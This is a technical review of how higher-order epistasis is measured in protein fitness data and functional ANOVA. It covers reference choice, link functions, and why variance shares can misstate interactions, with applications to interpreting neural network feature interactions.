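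In *The Influence of Higher-Order Epistasis on Biological Fitness Landscape Topography*, Weinreich, Lan and colleagues (2018) examined 16 published datasets to see whether the largest terms tend to have the lowest order. They ranked the terms in each dataset by size and compared this ranking with one that places every lower-order term before every higher-order one. The two rankings were positively correlated at the 5% significance level in 14 datasets, and eight of these correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The other two datasets, which measured a hormone receptor's sensitivity to cortisol and a bacterial enzyme's resistance to ampicillin, showed no clear relationship.

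The same set of genotypes can also show more or less higher-order epistasis depending on the phenotype measured. *Higher-order epistasis drives evolutionary unpredictability toward novel antibiotic resistance* describes a library of 55,296 variants of TEM-1, an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics. Epistasis was weak when the bacteria faced ampicillin, but extensive and often high-order when they faced aztreonam, an antibiotic new to the enzyme. Park and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that each of their datasets records only one phenotype.

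### Neural networks that stop at a chosen order

Experiments on whole proteins or long stretches of them measure only a small fraction of variants, usually those close to the natural sequence, so they can't fit a coefficient for every possible interaction.

One solution is to estimate the variance shares without estimating the individual terms. *Higher order epistasis and phenotypic prediction* (2022) does this by measuring how quickly the correlation between the phenotypes of two genotypes falls as the number of differences between the genotypes grows. In a purely additive system, the correlation falls in a straight line. Pairwise interactions add a quadratic component to the curve, and third-order interactions add a cubic one.

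Another solution is to limit the interaction order a neural network can represent. *Importance of higher-order epistasis in protein sequence-function relationships* does this with an "epistatic transformer". It keeps a transformer's attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a sequence, but omits the other nonlinear steps, which mix interactions of every order. One attention layer can represent interactions between two sites, two layers among up to four, and three layers among up to eight. A sigmoid at the end acts as the link function. Each added layer raises the held-out R² by roughly the share of variance due to the interaction orders it makes available. On simulated data with known interactions up to the eighth order, the estimated shares were close to the true values but slightly too low.

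In ten experimental datasets, interactions among three or more sites make up from almost none to about 60% of the epistatic variance. Their contribution is largest for the abundance of GRB2-SH3, a small protein domain, where they explain 15% of the total variance. In most of the other datasets they explain a modest share of the total, which agrees with Park's results.

The 15% depends on the sigmoid being the right link function, because any curvature it misses can look like an interaction. One of the paper's public reviewers questioned whether a sigmoid is enough. In the GRB2-SH3 data, however, the final predictions show no obvious leftover curvature, so a poor link function is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The same reviewer also asked for comparisons with other methods of detecting interactions and considered the interactions inside the attention layers opaque.

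Studies of protein stability suggest a simpler picture. In *One billion year old rules of protein stability revealed* (2025), Albert Escobedo describes the stability of SH3 domains as "more like Lego than Jenga", since changing one brick seldom threatens the whole structure. But researchers can predict stability well without measuring interactions of every order. The Wellcome Sanger Institute notes that a 2024 study by Faure and colleagues did not capture interactions among three or more mutations. If such a model predicts accurately, the missing terms can explain only a limited share of the variance among the variants tested, but its accuracy doesn't show which terms are missing.

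That limit may not hold for more distant variants. In data on the shell protein of the virus AAV2, pairwise interactions capture most of the epistatic variance close to the sequences used for fitting. Among variants that differ from those sequences by more than ten mutations on average, interactions among three to eight sites account for nearly all of the epistatic variance, or 10–12% of the total variance.

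Zhou, Martí-Gómez and colleagues (2025) help to explain this in *Learning sequence-function relationships with scalable, interpretable Gaussian processes*. They point out that in any pairwise model, the average predicted phenotype has to follow a quadratic curve as mutations accumulate from a chosen sequence. A quadratic that fits well over the first few mutations can be badly wrong after ten.

### Low order, sparsity and exceptional genotypes

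Discussions of these results often merge three findings that can each be true without the others: the variance is low-order, it is sparse (a few terms explain most of it), and no individual genotype has strong higher-order effects. A function whose only term is third-order is sparse but not low-order. If a function has thousands of equally small pairwise interactions, it is low-order, but no small set of terms explains most of its variance. Even if a function is both low-order and sparse, a few genotypes can depart sharply from what its main terms predict.

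The best-supported finding is that low-order terms explain most of the variance. This holds in the receptor and in all 20 of Park's datasets, though the evidence is weaker for variants with many mutations.

The evidence on sparsity is more mixed. In nearly all of Park's datasets, a few dozen terms at most explain 90% of the variance, whereas explaining 99% for the receptor takes more than 7,000. Differences in method explain part of this contrast. The last few percent of variance can require many small terms, and the two studies measured variance on different scales, one using the phenotype and the other the genetic score. Park's L1 penalty also removes many small terms, while the penalty that Metzger and colleagues used only shrinks them.

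There may also be a biological difference. Thousands of receptor variants with diverse sequences activate at least one target. No single amino acid or pair is enough to make a strong activator, so many moderate effects have to combine.

Park and colleagues estimate from the trend across their datasets that about 10,000 terms would explain 90% of the variance in a system of 100 two-state sites, which has about 10³⁰ possible terms. This estimate extrapolates far beyond their data, since their largest library has 160,000 genotypes. Identifying the right terms is also harder than estimating how many there are. Excluding the three smallest datasets, they needed to measure a median of 5% of all genotypes to predict 90% of the variance in the rest.

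The case against exceptional genotypes is the weakest of the three. In six datasets, the pairwise model's error never exceeded 20% of the phenotype's range. In the other 14, it exceeded 20% for 0.02% to 2% of genotypes. Some of these discrepancies may come from measurement error, but 2% of a library of 160,000 proteins would be 3,200 proteins.

Terms that account for little of the variance can also greatly change which evolutionary paths are likely. In the dataset where third-order terms account for only 1.2% of the variation, Sailer and Harms calculated how likely evolution was to acquire five mutations in each of the 120 possible orders. Adding the third-order terms shifted 34% of the probability to different orders.

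### Physical reasons that a network may lack

Protein physics may explain part of the low-order pattern. Park and colleagues used a link function with the same form as the equation for a molecule that switches between a working and a non-working state. The genetic score then corresponds to the difference in energy between the two states, and raising it by 2.3 multiplies the ratio of working to non-working molecules by ten. If mutations contribute separately to this energy, their effects add up on the score scale, even if they seem to interact in the measured phenotype.

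The experiments also leave most of each protein unchanged, so the mutated versions probably either keep the original fold or unfold entirely. A mutation that produced a different fold could alter many pairwise interactions at once, which would create higher-order epistasis. Park and colleagues suggest that the constant fold may explain why they found so little of it, but they have not confirmed this. To do so, they would need to compare these proteins with others that have much more higher-order epistasis, and they know of none.

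A trained network has no physical energy that its parts must contribute to separately, and experiments on networks often change far more of the system than protein mutagenesis does. Hiding half the words in a sentence is closer to replacing half of a protein than to changing four sites. A network's architecture doesn't guarantee low-order interactions either, since the epistatic transformer can represent interactions among eight sites with only three attention layers.

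Training might still favour low orders for reasons unrelated to physics. On simulated data, the epistatic transformer learned additive and pairwise structure before higher-order structure. *ORBIT-FMIB* (2026), a study of the protein language model ESM-2, cites earlier work that found the same progression in transformer training. It also cites Tsui and Aghazadeh, who recovered higher-order interactions from ESM-2's outputs for GB1 and other proteins, although the model was never trained on fitness measurements.

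*Beyond Tokens* (2026) tested how well neural networks recover experimentally measured interactions from learned protein representations. The networks recovered additive and pairwise effects much better than a linear model did, but their recovery of third-order and especially fourth-order effects was weaker and varied more between training runs. A network can contain strong high-order interactions that fail to match the measured ones, so this result doesn't show that the networks compute only low-order functions. Any low-order structure they do have may come from the protein data, which makes them weak evidence about networks trained on text or images.

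## How the reference point and the output scale change the measured interactions

Researchers can find different amounts of epistasis in the same measurements, depending on the reference point they choose and the scale on which they expect effects to add. Changing either one can turn an additive effect into an interaction, or the reverse.

### The same outputs measured from different points

Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, give an example in which only one of four combinations produces any output:

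| | Feature 2 off | Feature 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature 1 off** | 0 | 0 |
| **Feature 1 on** | 0 | 1 |

If a network outputs 1 when features 1 and 2 are both on and 0 otherwise, neither feature has an effect by itself relative to the combination with both off, so the whole output of 1 is interaction. The reference-free calculation starts from 0.25, the mean over all four combinations. The mean output with feature 1 on is 0.5, so its additive effect is +0.25, and feature 2 has the same effect. Adding both effects to the mean predicts 0.75 when both features are on, which leaves an interaction of 0.25. Additive effects account for two-thirds of the variance.

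Other starting points give other answers:

| Measured from | Changing feature 1 | Changing feature 2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Only feature 1 on | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Both on | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| The average | ±0.25 | ±0.25 | ±0.25 |

Park and colleagues use a table with the same values to argue that reference-based effects describe a whole system poorly. Depending on the reference, additive effects explain 0%, 33% or 67% of the variance. Those percentages are squared correlations, which ignore errors in the level and spread of the predictions. All three additive models fit the full table poorly by the stricter R² used for held-out predictions. Each scores −0.33 because it gets three outputs right and misses the fourth by 1.

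For two-state features, the reference-free interaction of a pair is a quarter of the average reference-based interaction over every setting of the other features. This is why the invented protein had a reference-based interaction of 8 and a reference-free interaction of 2. With only two features, there is nothing to average over, so the two interactions differ only by this factor and, for some references, in sign.

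A third feature can make them differ completely. In the earlier three-feature example, x₁ and x₃ have no reference-free pairwise interaction. But if all three features start at +1, their interaction is 9.5 − 8.5 − 2.5 + 3.5 = 2. If x₂ starts at −1 instead, the interaction is −2. Each value is correct for its reference point, and the two cancel in the reference-free average.

### Why errors grow with the order

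A reference-based interaction term of order k combines 2ᵏ measurements, so a pairwise term combines four and a third-order term eight. If the measurement errors are independent and each has variance ω, a term of order k has an error variance of 2ᵏω.

Reference-free terms average over many measurements. For n sites with q states each, Park and colleagues give the error variance of a term of order k as (q − 1)ᵏω/qⁿ. In a complete library of four sites with 20 amino acids each, the standard errors compare as follows, with the error of a single measurement as the unit:

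| Order | Reference-based | Reference-free |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1.41 | 0.01 |
| Pairwise | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| Third-order | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| Fourth-order | 4.00 | 0.90 |

Reference-based terms are also often larger, which offsets part of the difference. Averaging helps less as the order rises, and at fourth order each reference-free term depends mainly on one protein.

Park and colleagues simulated five sites with three states each, set every fifth-order effect to zero and added a little noise. The fifth-order terms they computed from a reference were larger than all the lower-order ones. They also applied reference-based models to the 20 protein datasets, using as the reference the natural or ancestral sequence that the original experimenters had designated. The median R² on more heavily mutated variants was below 0.2 for first-, second- and third-order models. This is good evidence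 against extrapolating from one sequence to a whole library, but it doesn't show that the effects near that sequence are wrong.

### The dispute over reference-free analysis

Dupic and colleagues, who had produced several of the 20 datasets, object that most of the original analyses fitted all the terms to all the data at once by least squares, rather than computing reference-based terms by subtraction. A model fitted this way makes exactly the same predictions as a reference-free model of the same order, because changing the codes from 0 and 1 to −1 and +1 only recombines the coefficients. They confirmed this on simulated data and on an antibody dataset. They argue that the original analyses were therefore just as robust to noise, and that Park's different conclusion comes from interpreting the coefficients differently.

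In their reply, *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture*, Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) accept that the predictions match but say the coefficients no longer mean what reference-based coefficients should. In the two-feature table, the true additive effects are zero when measured from both features off. An additive model fitted by least squares moves part of the interaction into the additive terms, so it gives each feature an effect of 0.5 and predicts −0.25 for the reference itself. Its variance share is the correct reference-free one, but its coefficients don't describe the effect of switching on a single feature.

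Dupic and colleagues concede that such estimates are often biased. Their main argument is that high-order interactions can be widespread, and can determine which evolutionary paths are open, while explaining little variance. In their simulation of 12 two-state sites, the third-order terms have the same total size as the additive terms, but including them barely raises R². Park and colleagues call this combination of large terms and little explained variance an illusion, produced by taking the variance shares from truncated models and the sizes of the terms from a complete model that amplifies noise.

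The illusion is possible, but even without noise or fitting, a large high-order term measured from a reference can occur alongside a small high-order share of the variance. For example, suppose three features produce an output of 1 only when all three are on. Measured from the state where all three are off, the system has only a third-order term. In the reference-free decomposition, its variance is 43% additive, 43% pairwise and 14% third-order.

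Noise is also a weak explanation for the terms that Dupic and colleagues defend in one antibody dataset, where some fifth-order coefficients reach 0.5. Their fifth-order model estimates 6,885 coefficients from up to 65,536 genotypes. With complete data, the error in each fifth-order coefficient would be about an eighth of the error in a single measurement. Bias from omitted sixth-order and higher terms is harder to rule out.

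Some of the remaining disagreement is about the purpose of the analysis. Dupic and colleagues want to know how an antibody evolved from its original form. Each step in that history was a substitution in a particular sequence, which is what a reference-based effect describes. They also point out that reference-free effects depend on which sites the experiment varies, so adding or fixing a site changes them all. Park and colleagues want to know how amino acids affect function across the whole library, so starting from any one sequence would be arbitrary. They add that a reference-free model can still give a mutation's effect in any sequence, by summing the terms the mutation changes. This is exact only if the model includes terms of every order.

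Sailer and Harms used both approaches on the same six sets of mutations. They measured from the average to divide the variance, and from the ancestor to find out how well its early mutations predict later evolution. In one set from a bacterium, additive effects measured in the ancestor gave a distribution of paths that overlapped the true one by 53.0% for two steps and 39.4% for three. Including pairwise interactions made the two-step prediction perfect, because the model then contained the fitness of every double mutant. But the overlap fell to 25.9% for three steps and to zero for four. A model built from reference-based effects can thus be exact near the reference but less accurate than a simpler model a few steps away.

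### One prompt or many masks

In a network experiment, the reference is usually the unperturbed prompt. Hiding two words, separately and then together, measures their interaction when the rest of the prompt is intact. Averaging over random masks instead gives their average interaction across versions of the prompt that are missing other words too.

The two methods can rank interactions in opposite orders. Suppose a phrase of eight words adds 4 to a logit if every word in it is visible, and two other words add 1 whenever both are visible. Measured from the full prompt, any two words of the phrase have an interaction of 4, and the other pair has an interaction of 1. But two words of the phrase interact only if its other six words are visible. When the masks hide each word half the time, this happens in one mask out of 64, so the average interaction is 4/64, or about 0.06, while the other pair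 still has an interaction of 1.

The fraction of words hidden matters as much as the choice of method. If the masks keep each word 90% of the time, the other six words of the phrase are all visible in 53% of masks. The average interaction rises to 2.1, and the phrase ranks first again. As the masks hide fewer words, the average approaches the reference-based value for the full prompt.

In a network with repeatable outputs, four runs give a pairwise interaction exactly, so Park's main practical argument for averaging, measurement noise, doesn't apply. The decision to average should depend on whether the experimenter wants to explain one output or describe the network's behaviour over a range of inputs. But using many masks doesn't make a study of one prompt general, because every masked input is still a version of that prompt.

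When the features are internal components, the reference-free interaction between two of them can depend on which other components vary. In the earlier GPT-2 experiment, ablating two feed-forward blocks gave an interaction of 0.216, measured from the intact model. If those two blocks are the only features, the reference-free interaction is a quarter of that, or 0.054. Ablating other blocks at random as well could change the reference-free value, but not the value measured from the intact model.

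The coding also affects which interactions appear in a fitted model. Dupic and colleagues point out that the two codings stop being equivalent under an L1 penalty, which pushes small coefficients to zero. With words coded 0 for hidden and 1 for visible, the eight-word phrase is a single eighth-order term of size 4. With −1 and +1, the same phrase becomes 255 coefficients and a contribution to the constant, each of size 4/256. A penalised fit could easily keep the single large term, if its candidate terms went up to eighth order, and lose most of the 255 small ones. Dupic and colleagues suggest that reference-based coding will often be the sparser choice for biochemical measurements, but call this speculation.

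### Logits, probabilities and loss

The output scale can create interactions between features that act independently. Suppose a language model is choosing between two words, and d is the logit of the correct word minus the logit of the other. The correct word's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Suppose also that two features each raise d by 2, whether or not the other feature is present.

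If d starts at −4, the correct word has a probability of 0.018. Either feature raises it to 0.119, and both raise it to 0.500. Adding the separate effects would give only 0.220, so on the probability scale the features have an interaction of +0.28. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points and for the loss:

| Starting value of d | Interaction in d | In probability | In loss |
|---|---|---|---|
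| −4 | 0 | +0.28 | +0.46 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | +0.87 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.28 | +0.46 |

The same two features can reinforce each other, act independently or weaken each other's effects, depending on the correct word's initial probability. In the loss, the interaction is always positive here, so the two features together reduce the loss by less than the sum of their separate reductions. When the model is very wrong, the loss is almost a straight line in d, so the interaction is nearly zero (0.002 when starting from d = −10).

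A difference between two logits is usually best for studying how components combine inside a network, because it leaves out the nonlinearity of the final softmax. A single logit is riskier, because it can show an interaction that raises every logit equally and so leaves the probabilities unchanged. Probability is better for studying how often the model will produce a certain word. The loss suits questions about overall performance, but it depends on the logits of every word in the vocabulary and generally isn't additive even if each logit is.

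Prompts start at different points on the curve that maps logit difference to loss, so features that never interact in the logit difference can interact differently in the loss on each prompt. If the loss is averaged over many prompts, no single transformation of the average can remove these interactions.

Some interactions remain when the output scale changes. If a feature raises the output in one context and lowers it in another, which geneticists call sign epistasis, no increasing function of the output can make its effects additive. Metzger and colleagues found that about half of the variance due to interactions in the ancestral receptor involves sign epistasis, so a different increasing function would be unlikely to remove that half.

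### What a link function does

Protein researchers often have to estimate the curve that relates summed mutation effects to the measured output from the same data as the effects themselves. Sailer and Harms simulated what happens when this curve is ignored. They gave five mutations purely additive effects, passed the sums through a gently saturating curve and analysed the results as if the scale were linear. The analysis produced interactions up to the fourth order, although the simulated effects included none.

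They also showed how to tell a nonlinear scale from specific interactions. On a plot of measured outputs against additive predictions, a nonlinear scale makes the points follow a curve, while specific interactions scatter them around it. In a simulation with both, they fitted the curve, used it to make the scale linear, and then calculated the effects. The recovered effects matched the true ones with an R² of 0.928, compared with 0.242 without the correction.

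An early study of this kind, *Genotype to Phenotype Mapping and the Fitness Landscape of the E. coli lac Promoter* (Otwinowski and Nemenman, 2013), examined the *lac* promoter, a stretch of DNA that controls the genes a bacterium uses to digest lactose. It analysed about 129,000 mutated sequences, which earlier experimenters had sorted into nine brightness classes. Background fluorescence dominated the dimmest classes, so equal steps in class number didn't mean equal steps in gene activity. Otwinowski and Nemenman therefore gave each class a new value, choosing the values that an additive model could predict best. They required only that the values rise from dim to bright, without assuming a sigmoid. The new values raised the additive R² from 0.476 to 0.514.

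They then kept those values and added pairwise interactions, which explained about 7% of the variance that any model could explain. They warn that this figure is biased downward because they had already chosen the scale to favour additive effects. Of the 629 interactions in their model, 62% were antagonistic, meaning that two mutations with effects in the same direction have a smaller combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. A sigmoid would produce the same pattern. If mutations add to the energy with which proteins bind the DNA, and gene activity levels off once binding is strong, each further increase in binding energy raises activity less.

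Park and colleagues fit the curve and the genetic effects together. They add up the effects of a genotype to get its score s, and then calculate the phenotype as

y = L + (U − L)/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

where L and U are the lowest and highest values the phenotype can take. Near either limit, a mutation can change the score a great deal and the phenotype hardly at all. The curve accounts for this with two numbers, whereas a linear model would need many interactions.

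Much of the simplicity they report depends on this curve. Without it, the median R² falls from just over 0.9 to 0.59 for their additive models and from 0.96 to 0.87 for their pairwise models. The effect is largest where most measurements are at a limit. In the antibody dataset where 99.9% of variants bind too weakly to detect, adding the curve raises the additive model's R² from 0.01 to 0.97.

### Variance of the score or of the output

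An analyst who uses a link function can divide the variance of either the underlying score, as Metzger and colleagues did, or the phenotype, as Park and colleagues did. The percentages from these two approaches are not directly comparable.

If d starts at −4, the two features that each raise it by 2 produce the values −4, −2, −2 and 0, whose variance is entirely additive. Interaction accounts for 14% of the variance in the corresponding probabilities and 1% of the variance in the loss.

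Variance in the score also includes differences that nobody observed. Almost 99% of the receptor's combinations fell into the null class, but the model still assigns them different scores, based on how their amino acids behave in other combinations. Most of the variation in the score may therefore lie among proteins that looked equally inactive in the experiment. Variance in the phenotype has the opposite problem, because it excludes any difference below the detection limit.

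The variances of the terms add up exactly only to the variance of the score, which is the sum of the effects. When a link function maps the score to the phenotype, the rise in R² from adding pairwise terms is a useful measure of their contribution to prediction, but it is no longer exactly their share of the phenotype's variance.

### Whether a curve can hide real interactions

Dupic and colleagues object that a link function can hide real interactions. They simulated 12 sites with additive effects and four pairwise interactions, all negative, on a linear scale. When they plotted the outputs against the predictions of an additive model, the points followed a curve, as if the instrument had reached its limit. An analyst could easily correct for this nonexistent limit and miss the four interactions.

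Park and colleagues reran this simulation with some noise added. The true variance was 83% additive and 17% pairwise. A pairwise model recovered 83.5% and 16.5% without the sigmoid, and 83.7% and 16.3% with it. An additive model with the sigmoid slightly overestimated the additive share, as Dupic and colleagues had feared. That error disappeared when Park and colleagues made the interactions a third as strong. They consider the original interactions, which were about six times as large as the additive effects, unrealistic.

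In another test, they generated data with realistic interactions and no limits, based on an antibody dataset in which almost every measurement was within range. The fitted sigmoid's limits were so far outside the data that it was effectively a straight line. These results are good evidence for fitting a two-parameter sigmoid together with pairwise terms, but not for using a more flexible curve or fitting a curve to an additive model alone. If no two genotypes had the same additive score, a curve free to bend anywhere could pass through every point and leave no interactions.

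The two groups also disagree about whether some of the limits are real. In many of the datasets the phenotype is a binding energy, to which mutations should contribute additively, so Dupic and colleagues see no reason to transform it. Park and colleagues answer that experimenters infer these energies from fluorescence, which has a limited range. In one antibody dataset, more than 30% of variants cluster around an affinity of 9.5 on a logarithmic scale, and none reaches 10. Dupic and colleagues note that the same technique recorded values above 10 for a different antibody, and they trace several such clusters to particular mutations. The cluster is strong evidence of a ceiling, but the ceiling could come from either the instrument or the antibody. Dupic and colleagues would measure the instrument's curve separately where possible, instead of estimating it from the mutations.

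A network's output can be read directly, without a measuring instrument that might distort it, and the formula that turns logits into probabilities is known exactly. If the output stays at a floor under most masks, the network itself produces that floor, and a fitted curve may remove the effect the experiment was meant to find. For example, an additive model with a link function can almost perfectly reproduce the earlier output that is 1 only when three features are all on, even though the model has no interaction terms. If each active feature adds 10 to a score, and a sigmoid is applied to the score minus 25, the result is 0.993 with all three features on and 0.007 with any two.

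Testing more features can show whether this description is correct. Suppose features 4, 5 and 6 form a second group that works the same way, so either complete group produces the output. In an additive model, the scores of the mixed sets {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5, 6} add up to the same total as the scores of the two complete groups. At least one mixed set must therefore score at least as high as one of the groups, and a single rising curve would wrongly give it a high output. Running the network on the mixed sets would expose the error, whereas testing each group separately would not.

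## What a variance share says about how features interact

Suppose an experimenter perturbs a network's features and finds that additive effects explain 95% of the variance in its output. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. The additive share of the variance is large.
2. A large additive share means that the features interact very little.
3. The network therefore treats its features separately.

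Hahn and colleagues write that the low mean dimensions in Hoyt and Owen's experiments would suggest that networks use low-order interactions. This conclusion doesn't follow, even if the measurement is accurate, because a mechanism that consists only of an interaction can also have a large additive share.

### The same AND gate at different frequencies

The simplest counterexample is the earlier two-feature output that is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise, known as an AND gate. Code each feature as 1 when present and 0 when absent, so that the output is x₁x₂, and suppose that each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. The output then divides into a mean, two additive effects and an interaction:

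x₁x₂ = p² + p(x₁ − p) + p(x₂ − p) + (x₁ − p)(x₂ − p)

A feature coded this way has variance p(1 − p), so each additive effect contributes p³(1 − p) to the output variance, and the interaction contributes p²(1 − p)². The interaction's share of the total is therefore (1 − p)/(1 + p).

| p | Average effect of adding one feature | Total variance | Additive share | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
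| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0099 | 18% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1539 | 95% | 5% |

The rows all use the same gate and differ only in how often each feature's partner is present. At p = 0.9 the partner is nearly always present, so removing a feature usually changes the output from 1 to 0, which an additive model can describe. At p = 0.1 the partner is usually missing, so a feature seldom has any effect on its own.

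Variance shares can be even more misleading for larger gates. For an AND gate with any number of features, the variance share of order k equals the probability that exactly k features are absent, given that at least one is absent. With ten features at p = 0.9, the output is 1 only if all ten are present, yet additive effects account for 59% of the variance, pairwise interactions for 30% and third-order terms for 9%. A third-order model would therefore explain 98% of the variance of this tenth-order mechanism, compared with 17% at p = 0.5.

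### Statistical and functional epistasis

Geneticists distinguish two kinds of epistasis. *Functional epistasis*, also called physiological or biological epistasis, is a property of the mechanism and describes how the output responds when particular states occur together. *Statistical epistasis* is the variation in a population that remains after the best additive fit. For the AND gate in the table, functional epistasis is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 at every p, while the share of variance due to statistical epistasis falls from 82% to 5% as p rises.

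The missing interaction variance has become additive variance. *Discovering non-additive heritability using additive GWAS summary statistics* gives a formula that shows how. If each individual has one copy of every gene and no interactions involve more than two sites, a site's average effect is its own effect plus the sum of its pairwise interactions, each multiplied by the frequency of the partner's state. (The published formula has an extra factor of 2 because people carry two copies.) A feature in the AND gate has no effect of its own and one interaction of size 1, so its average effect is 0 + 1 × p = p, as in the table.

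When features are independent, an additive mechanism produces no interaction variance, however frequent each feature is. Any real interaction variance therefore proves that the mechanism isn't additive on the chosen output scale. If the interaction share is exactly zero and every combination of feature states occurs, the mechanism must be additive. But experiments usually find a small share above zero, which doesn't determine how strong the interactions are.

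Geneticists have not settled how much this matters for real traits. *Open problems in human trait genetics* describes a common view that genes interact widely at the molecular level but that statistical epistasis is small. However, it lists as an open question whether the additive model is even roughly true.

### Why genetic variance is mostly additive

Additive variance dominates in most data. *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (Hill, Goddard and Visscher, 2008) compiles twin correlations for 86 human traits. The correlations averaged 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins. Fraternal twins share half as much additive variation as identical twins, so purely additive variance would produce this two-to-one ratio. Shared environments and non-additive effects could also produce it if they cancelled out, but Hill and colleagues consider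 that unlikely.

They offer two explanations for the pattern. Genes may interact very little, or they may interact while one version of most genes is rare. To show the second explanation can work, they analysed a model in which the trait depends only on whether two loci match. People with two identical copies at each locus have the highest value if the loci match and the lowest if they don't, and everyone else is halfway between. If the less common version of each gene has a frequency of 0.1, the additive share is 88%. It falls to 69% at a frequency of 0.2, 43% at 0.3, 14% at 0.4 and zero at 0.5.

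When most people have the same version of one gene, the other gene nearly always acts against the same background, so its average effect is close to its effect in that background. Few people have the combinations that would reveal the interaction.

The AND gate at p = 0.1 seems to contradict this, since its features are rare and its variance is mostly interaction. Neither feature has any effect when the other is absent, as it usually is. But the total variance is also less than a fifteenth of its value at p = 0.9. Hill and colleagues report that, in a wide range of models, the frequencies that make the additive share small also make the total variance small. So when many loci contribute to a trait, those with mostly additive variance account for most of the total variance. If many pairs of sites formed AND gates, with every frequency drawn at random between 0 and 1, interactions would account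 for only 20% of the combined variance.

The theory explains how interacting genes could produce additive variance, but it is weaker evidence that they do. One test compares ordinary populations with crosses between inbred lines, where allele frequencies are close to one half and interactions should be easier to see. Hill and colleagues made this comparison in maize and could neither accept nor reject the hypothesis that such crosses have proportionally much more epistatic variance. They also note that the additive share can fall towards zero in models where many genes can substitute for one another, although such models poorly fit the observed resemblance between relatives.

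The shares vary widely in studies of yeast. *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation* reports that additive effects explain 43% of trait variance on average and two-way interactions explain 9%. In *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits*, genetic differences explain 95–99% of the variance after 72 hours in each of ten growth conditions. Additive effects explain 76% in cadmium chloride but only 38% in rich medium.

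In a network experiment, the experimenter, rather than evolution, sets the frequencies. An experimenter who keeps each word 90% of the time makes absence rare, and should expect a large additive share for the same reason that Hill and colleagues do.

### Giving another kind of term the first claim

The size of the additive share also depends on the partition's rule that additive effects come first. *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis* (Huang and Mackay, 2016) shows what happens when other terms come first.

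The AND gate illustrates a simple version of their argument. At p = 0.9, the sum x₁ + x₂ explains 95% of the variance of the product x₁x₂. Because a squared correlation is the same in both directions, the product also explains 95% of the variance of the sum. If the output were the sum, an analyst who fitted the product first would conclude that this purely additive output was almost entirely an interaction.

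Huang and Mackay did the same with the heights of 5,497 people. They fitted the usual additive model, then a model in which the rarer version of each genetic variant is recessive, and then one made only of products of randomly paired variants. Both alternative models gave higher estimated shares of the variance than the additive one. By the usual reasoning, height would be both mostly additive and mostly non-additive. They conclude that neither argument is correct, and they don't recommend their alternative models for anything beyond this demonstration.

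This is strong evidence against inferring a mechanism from the size of a variance component, even though the reference-free partition is unique for each design.

### Features that occur together

Correlation between features can hide an interaction completely. If the two features of the AND gate always occur together, every input has both or neither. The output then equals x₁, x₂, and their average, so an additive model predicts it perfectly.

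In ordinary English text, "Hong" and "Kong" nearly always appear together. A network might raise a logit when either word appears or only when both do, and its outputs on ordinary text would be nearly the same in either case.

The interaction share falls gradually as the correlation between the two features rises. If each feature is present half the time and their correlation is r, the AND gate's interaction share is (1 − r)/(3 − r). It is 33% when r is 0, 20% when r is 0.5, 5% when r is 0.9, and zero when r is 1.

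Geneticists call this *linkage disequilibrium*, meaning that states at different sites occur together more or less often than their separate frequencies would predict. It is common among sites close to each other on a chromosome, because offspring tend to inherit them together. Hill and colleagues point out that if B always occurs with C, and b with c, in their matching model, the two loci behave like a single locus, and the epistatic variance becomes additive or dominance variance.

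The opposite case, in which two features never occur together, also hides interactions. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which the combination (1, 1) never occurs. A constant and two additive effects can fit any outputs on the three remaining combinations. An OR gate (1 if at least one feature is present), an XOR gate (1 if exactly one is present) and a simple sum are therefore indistinguishable on those combinations, though they are different mechanisms.

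### Generalised functional ANOVA

The earlier recipe of averages and subtractions fails when features are dependent. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, apply it to a purely additive function of two correlated variables, β₁x₁ + β₂x₂. Each variable's average effect then includes part of the other's, because a high x₁ usually comes with a high x₂. Subtracting both average effects from the function leaves a remainder that the recipe counts as an interaction, although the function has none. If the coefficients and variances are all 1 and the correlation is 0.5, the two average effects each have a variance of 2.25 and the interaction has a variance of 0.75. These add up to 5.25, but the function's actual variance is 3.

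Generalised functional ANOVA avoids the false interaction by requiring less than complete independence of the terms. Each term must be uncorrelated with every function of any smaller subset of its features. The interaction of features 1 and 2 therefore can't contain anything that either feature could explain alone, but the additive effects of the two features may be correlated with each other. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces this requirement, called hierarchical orthogonality, to work by Stone in 1994. Hooker named the method in 2007, when he restated it as the problem of finding the best-fitting set of terms that meets the requirement.

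*Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) gives an explicit solution for two-state features. It divides each Walsh–Fourier product of −1s and +1s by the probability of the states that product involves. When these functions are averaged over the population, the probabilities cancel and leave equal numbers of +1s and −1s, so the averages that must be zero are zero. If all combinations of states are equally common, the functions are the ordinary Walsh–Fourier products.

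The method attributes 26.7% of the AND gate's variance to each additive effect and 20% to the interaction when the features have frequencies of one half and a correlation of 0.5. The remaining 26.7% comes from the covariance between the two additive effects. This share belongs to the additive part of the model, but dividing it between the features requires a further rule.

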